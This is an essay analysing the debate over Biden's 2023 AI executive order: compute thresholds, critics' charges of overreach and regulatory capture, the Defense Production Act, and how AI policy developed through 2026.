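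Biden's Commerce Department used the 10^26 threshold again in a January 2025 export rule, which added a control on the unpublished weights of advanced models. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement (Thompson Hine, 2025). It also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But in March 2026 the department withdrew a final rule meant to rescind parts of the export rule (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

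### Training compute as a measure of danger

All these rules are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable and therefore more dangerous. Training compute was a good proxy for capability in 2023, and Epoch AI still finds that the two rise together when capability is measured by test scores. But the proxy has become less reliable as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

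One way to improve a model without using more computing power is to train it more efficiently. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The article suggests that other companies had gained more from experiments with training methods. Mowshowitz's warning about better algorithms was therefore well founded, but the example also counts against assuming that every model above 10^26 operations is more dangerous than smaller ones.

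Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lawmakers can fairly easily account for this by including its computing in the total. The proposed federal rule defined training broadly enough to cover it, but applied the threshold to a "training run", so a company might have argued that each stage was a separate run. California's law avoids this by adding the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that used for the original training.

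Inference, the computing done when people use a model, is a harder problem. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Biden's order nor the EU's AI Act attached any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. That hundredfold gap is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the user has to pay for the extra computing each time. Still, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores because the usual relationship between the two might not hold.

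*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. But Biden's order provided a rough check, because officials who knew the size of a company's cluster could work out the most computing the cluster could have done in a given time.

The main alternative to a computing threshold is to test what a model can do. Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing relies on a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers a stronger basis for review than the one in Biden's order. But a benchmark needs a model to test, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that developers often discover a system's abilities only after training or even release. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, so it is useful for deciding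 which projects officials should hear about early, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous the finished model will be.

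## The charge of government overreach

Mowshowitz called much of the opposition to the order "unhinged", but he shared some of its assumptions. Some opponents had misread the text. Others had a plausible theory of how light regulation becomes heavy, or a serious complaint about the statute Biden used.

### A limit on mathematics

David Johnston wrote on Twitter that the government had "just issued a limit on the amount of Math" Americans were allowed to do. Mowshowitz expected this to become the standard talking point. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already put "Legalize math" in his Twitter profile.

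The order set no such limit. A company could train a model of any size, provided it told the Commerce Department about the largest training runs. Ben Thompson made a related mistake in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, where he wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits if they were "registered and approved", although the order did not require approval.

Another critic, whom Mowshowitz calls Varun, thought the order essentially banned open models with more than 10 billion parameters, because developers had to report how they protected the weights. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could comply by emailing the government to say it had protected the weights by posting them on a file-sharing network. Varun also imagined officials demanding the location of a Florida man's basement computer because he had lent it to a volunteer search for alien signals. Mowshowitz answered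 that he did not particularly care. A better reply is that the order required reports only on clusters in a single data center.

A more careful version of the complaint was about what officials would do next. Brian Chau, whom Mowshowitz treats as a voice of reason, thought that limits on computing were basically fine, but worried about the other uses the administration would find for a register of models and data centers. Jeff Garzik, a software developer, recalled the early 1990s, when the government allowed companies to export only weak encryption. He predicted that favored corporations would have unlimited computing while everyone else had to use lesser models. Both objections are predictions about later rules, so they depend on the ratchet argument.

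### The ratchet argument

The order's requirements were light, but the argument is that reporting requirements tend to grow and that cheaper computing would bring more firms under them. If safety would not justify that growth, the argument goes, people should resist while the rules are still weak.

Nabeel Qureshi wrote that regulations usually start out reasonable and then tighten without ever loosening. His example was institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok remarked sarcastically that no law that merely called for reports had ever turned into an enormous waste of time. Mowshowitz mentioned an obvious precedent, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before approving it, a process that has often taken years.

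Both examples differ from the order because a researcher can't start a study, and an agency can't approve a project, until the paperwork is finished. Opponents can also sue over an inadequate environmental study. Under Biden's order, a company could train its model without waiting for the Commerce Department, and outsiders had no right to enforce the order in court. A reporting duty of this kind is unlikely to cripple an industry by itself, but the critics feared it would lead to a duty to get permission.

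Adam Thierer described how that might happen in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. NIST had already written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Thierer thought the order would let agencies gradually turn this and other guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime" without a new law from Congress. They could do so through the terms of federal contracts, for example, or the Federal Trade Commission's power to police unfair business practices.

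Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of that commission, later gave Congress a more detailed account in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Chilson, a company that claims to follow a voluntary standard but doesn't can face a deception case. The commission has also cited accepted best practice when arguing that a company's poor data security was unfair to consumers. Courts could adopt the government's testing standards as the measure of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Ignoring the guidance can therefore be expensive even though it is officially voluntary.

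The charge of overreach is the strongest part of the critics' case, and Mowshowitz's reply doesn't really answer it. He complained on Twitter that he had spent hours reading the order only to confirm that it was "all report requests", but Chilson counted only 17 reports among its 136 deliverables, alongside 32 new guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations.

Mowshowitz accepted most of the argument's premises. He wrote that slippery-slope arguments are usually valid, and that this one was the correct reason to worry about the order. He agreed that a fixed threshold would catch more training runs over time. He also acknowledged that the reports might expand into a burden that safety did not require, though he didn't expect this. A reader commenting on his companion post called such growth "a guarantee".

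Mowshowitz disagreed with the critics about whether heavier rules would be justified. He thought that more capable models would eventually make costly safety requirements or outright prohibitions necessary, and wrote that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point." When Varun complained that the order treated large models as guilty until proven innocent, Mowshowitz replied that this description of the order was fiction, but that he hoped it would be the law within a few years. That hope makes it harder for him to reassure critics that the order is only a reporting requirement.

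Some of Mowshowitz's allies agreed with the critics that the order would make later rules easier to write. One LessWrong commenter welcomed this and valued the order for putting terms such as "model weights" into government documents. The same commenter thought the accelerationists' angry reactions were "commendably wise, given their worldviews", because they had noticed a threat early and resisted while they still could. Another reader, commenting on the companion post, pointed out that people worried about extinction reason in the same way, since they want to restrain AI before it becomes dangerous.

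So the ratchet argument can't settle whether the order was good, because that depends on whether a person wants the later rules, as Mowshowitz had written in his first post. He gave Andreessen and Suhail Doshi credit for focusing on the part of the order that mattered most.

A harder objection for Mowshowitz is that rules might tighten in the wrong places. An order with 136 deliverables could leave hospitals and small software firms with years of paperwork while doing little about the largest models. Mowshowitz agreed that regulations are often badly aimed. But his case for accepting rules that tighten but rarely loosen works only if they tighten mainly around the few companies he is worried about.

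### Regulating applications instead of models

Andrew Ng argued that officials should regulate AI "at the application layer", meaning the products people build with it, such as a medical device or a self-driving car. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, agreed and gave an example of what a computing threshold would miss. Someone could download a small model that recognizes objects in images, train it to classify people by ethnicity, and put it on a robot dog armed with a gun. The model would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of the computing used to train a large language model.

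Fan was right that the reporting threshold would never have covered this weapon, but it was meant for a different danger. Fan's builder knows exactly what he is making, and laws against murder and illegal weapons already apply to him. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that officials can't regulate very large general models use by use, because nobody can reliably predict what those models will be able to do. He considered a computing threshold the light-touch approach.

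Mowshowitz's main reply concerned models whose weights anyone can download. He argued that once a developer releases such a model, people will use it for anything it can be made to do, even if some uses are forbidden. To enforce rules on use, the government would have to check the commands people give to every sufficiently general model. Rules on training need to cover only a few large concentrations of computing power, so he thought they would involve much less surveillance.

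The reply is convincing for models whose weights have been released but weaker for models that people use through a company's servers. The company already handles every request and can refuse or report some, so rules on use are at least workable there. Mowshowitz also argued that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous as soon as a person could read its output, whatever the application. That would justify rules on the model in both cases, but few of his opponents accepted the premise.

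He also pointed out that almost all of the order already dealt with applications. Ng and Fan were objecting to the exception, in section 4.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a rule is supposed to restrain shape it to their own advantage. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky (2023) accused the largest AI developers of this. He imagined a government that had been frightened of databases decades ago and let only IBM build large ones, under rules IBM had helped write. He admitted that he had no idea where the order's computing thresholds came from, but guessed that people testifying before Congress had proposed numbers that would not interfere with their own plans. He also counted 29 senior officials with a role in AI policy, and thought only the largest companies had the resources to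 deal with them all.

In Stratechery, Thompson counted the signatories of a Center for AI Safety statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They included 81 people from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft. No one from Apple or Amazon had signed, and only two junior employees had signed from Meta, which was giving its models away. Thompson noted that the early winners in AI were still building it, and concluded that they seemed the most eager to alarm Washington.

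The pattern is suggestive, but another explanation is that the companies building the most advanced models also employ the most people who have thought about where those models might lead. Thompson's theory is also rather flexible. Under it, OpenAI's people signed because their company was ahead, and Google's signed because their company was slow to release products and would benefit from caution.

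The order fits the theory badly. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm's analysis for its clients, reports a Biden official as saying that the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones. Those were the incumbents' own next models, the opposite of what Sinofsky suspected. Small companies had nothing to report. The officials Sinofsky counted sat on a council that coordinated the agencies' work, and a startup did not have to visit each of them.

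Mowshowitz mostly answered this charge by asking what compliance would cost. He couldn't see anything expensive that a data center's owner would have to do, and said he would love it if these were the worst worries about regulatory capture. He also noted that Bindu Reddy, the head of an AI company and a firm opponent of the order, had concluded that the order was, if anything, bad for OpenAI.

A licensing system would serve incumbents much better than the order, because they can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. Critics could therefore reasonably fear that the order might lead to regulatory capture, though the order itself did not fit that description well.

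### The Defense Production Act

Mowshowitz came closest to agreeing with the critics on the legal basis for the reporting requirements. He wrote that it was "terrible" that presidents kept invoking the Defense Production Act, and credited the libertarian magazine Reason with raising the issue. But he didn't examine whether Biden's use of the act was legal.

Chilson argued that it was not. First, he said, Congress wrote the Act to help the government get the goods it needs for defense, but Biden was using it to demand confidential information about commercial products. Second, Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and Chilson thought a president could not regulate in its place by referring generally to an old statute. Finally, he described the Act as an emergency power and saw no emergency. The order imposed its duties on an "ongoing" basis.

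The Commerce Department gave its answer in a 2024 proposal in the Federal Register. The Defense Production Act lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administering it, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The department reasoned that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to depend on AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and how well their developers protected them from attack. The department said the government also needed to prepare defense companies for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

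Chilson's emergency argument is the weakest of the three. The clause the department relied on covers ordinary studies of industry, and he acknowledged that officials commonly used it that way. The law also defines national defense broadly. Morrison Foerster noted that the definition includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and preparation for hazards to civilians, but left open whether this was enough to support the order.

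His point about purpose is stronger. A test of whether a model can copy itself has little bearing on whether American factories can supply the military. The department said such results would help officials decide whether to invest in safer systems or in defenses against dangerous ones. That is a possible reason for collecting them, but it reads like a justification lawyers found after the White House had decided what information it wanted.

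Others were divided over the order's use of the Act. The New Atlantis's *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) held that the order "surely strains the law's intent". A Lawfare article similarly argued that Congress had meant the Act's information-gathering powers to play only a marginal role. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* named the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI, though it accepted that full oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

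No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Doshi had offered at least $100,000 toward any lawsuit against an agency that tried to carry out the order. Mowshowitz couldn't see how such a case would work, because a person usually has to be harmed by a rule to challenge it. The obvious plaintiffs were the few companies that had to report, but several of them had already voluntarily promised the White House similar disclosures, so they had little reason to sue.

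### The forecasts after 2023

The order's expansion of government power turned out to be reversible. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy of removing barriers to AI development. *Safety First* (Wolfe 2023) had warned Reason's readers that the order could be revoked.

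The rules had begun to tighten before the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had gone from a single survey to proposing open-ended quarterly reports, and had reused the order's threshold in an export control. This is roughly what the critics had predicted, and it happened quickly. Nobody can know whether the tightening would have continued, because the people who wanted to resist early got the repeal they wanted.

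In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Biden had used the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its power to force companies to accept contracts, which Rozenshtein considers far more coercive. But he also thinks Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all.

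Chilson warned in 2024 that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. Hegseth's threat is the best evidence that Chilson was right to worry. But Hegseth wanted a company to drop some of its safeguards, while Biden had asked companies to report on theirs.

In June, Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. It called for a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover, and a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Mowshowitz disagreed, calling the arrangement a "de facto mandatory" licensing requirement because a company that refused to take part would face the president's displeasure.

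He still preferred it to no action, though he thought people might come to regret it. He worried about the secrecy, the large role for intelligence agencies and the government's power to choose which companies got early access. He saw the parts of Biden's order on the most advanced models as a lost chance to regulate in a way that was hard to abuse. Free-market critics were uneasy too. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the rejection of formal licensing but saw hints of a growing government role in selecting "trusted partners".

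On 12 June, soon after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The department had cited export-control law in a confidential letter telling the company that it now needed a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful, because a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model.

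The department let the models return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two episodes as proof that Trump's voluntary system was really a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes the result as licensing in practice and notes that the administration had not published its framework as of October.

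The government had therefore come close to the outcome the critics feared in 2023, but very little of it came from Biden's order. Trump's order used a test of hacking ability rather than a computing threshold, and the letter to Anthropic relied on a separate statute. According to Harvard Law Review, a Biden-era control on model weights might have given the department another legal route, but Trump's officials had abandoned it. Thierer had expected agencies to slowly make voluntary guidance binding. Instead, an administration that had promised to leave AI alone changed course when it saw what the newest models could do.

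That sequence partly supports Mowshowitz's view that more capable models would themselves create pressure for control. It doesn't show that the control was well judged, or even that safety was the main motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suggests that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic. By the end of June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) was reporting that some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

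In 2023, just after answering Garzik, Mowshowitz joked that some critics seemed to be reading a different order that had travelled back in time "from a possible 2026". Garzik had predicted powerful models for favored companies and lesser ones for everyone else. He was wrong about Biden's order, but his prediction fairly described a few weeks in June 2026.
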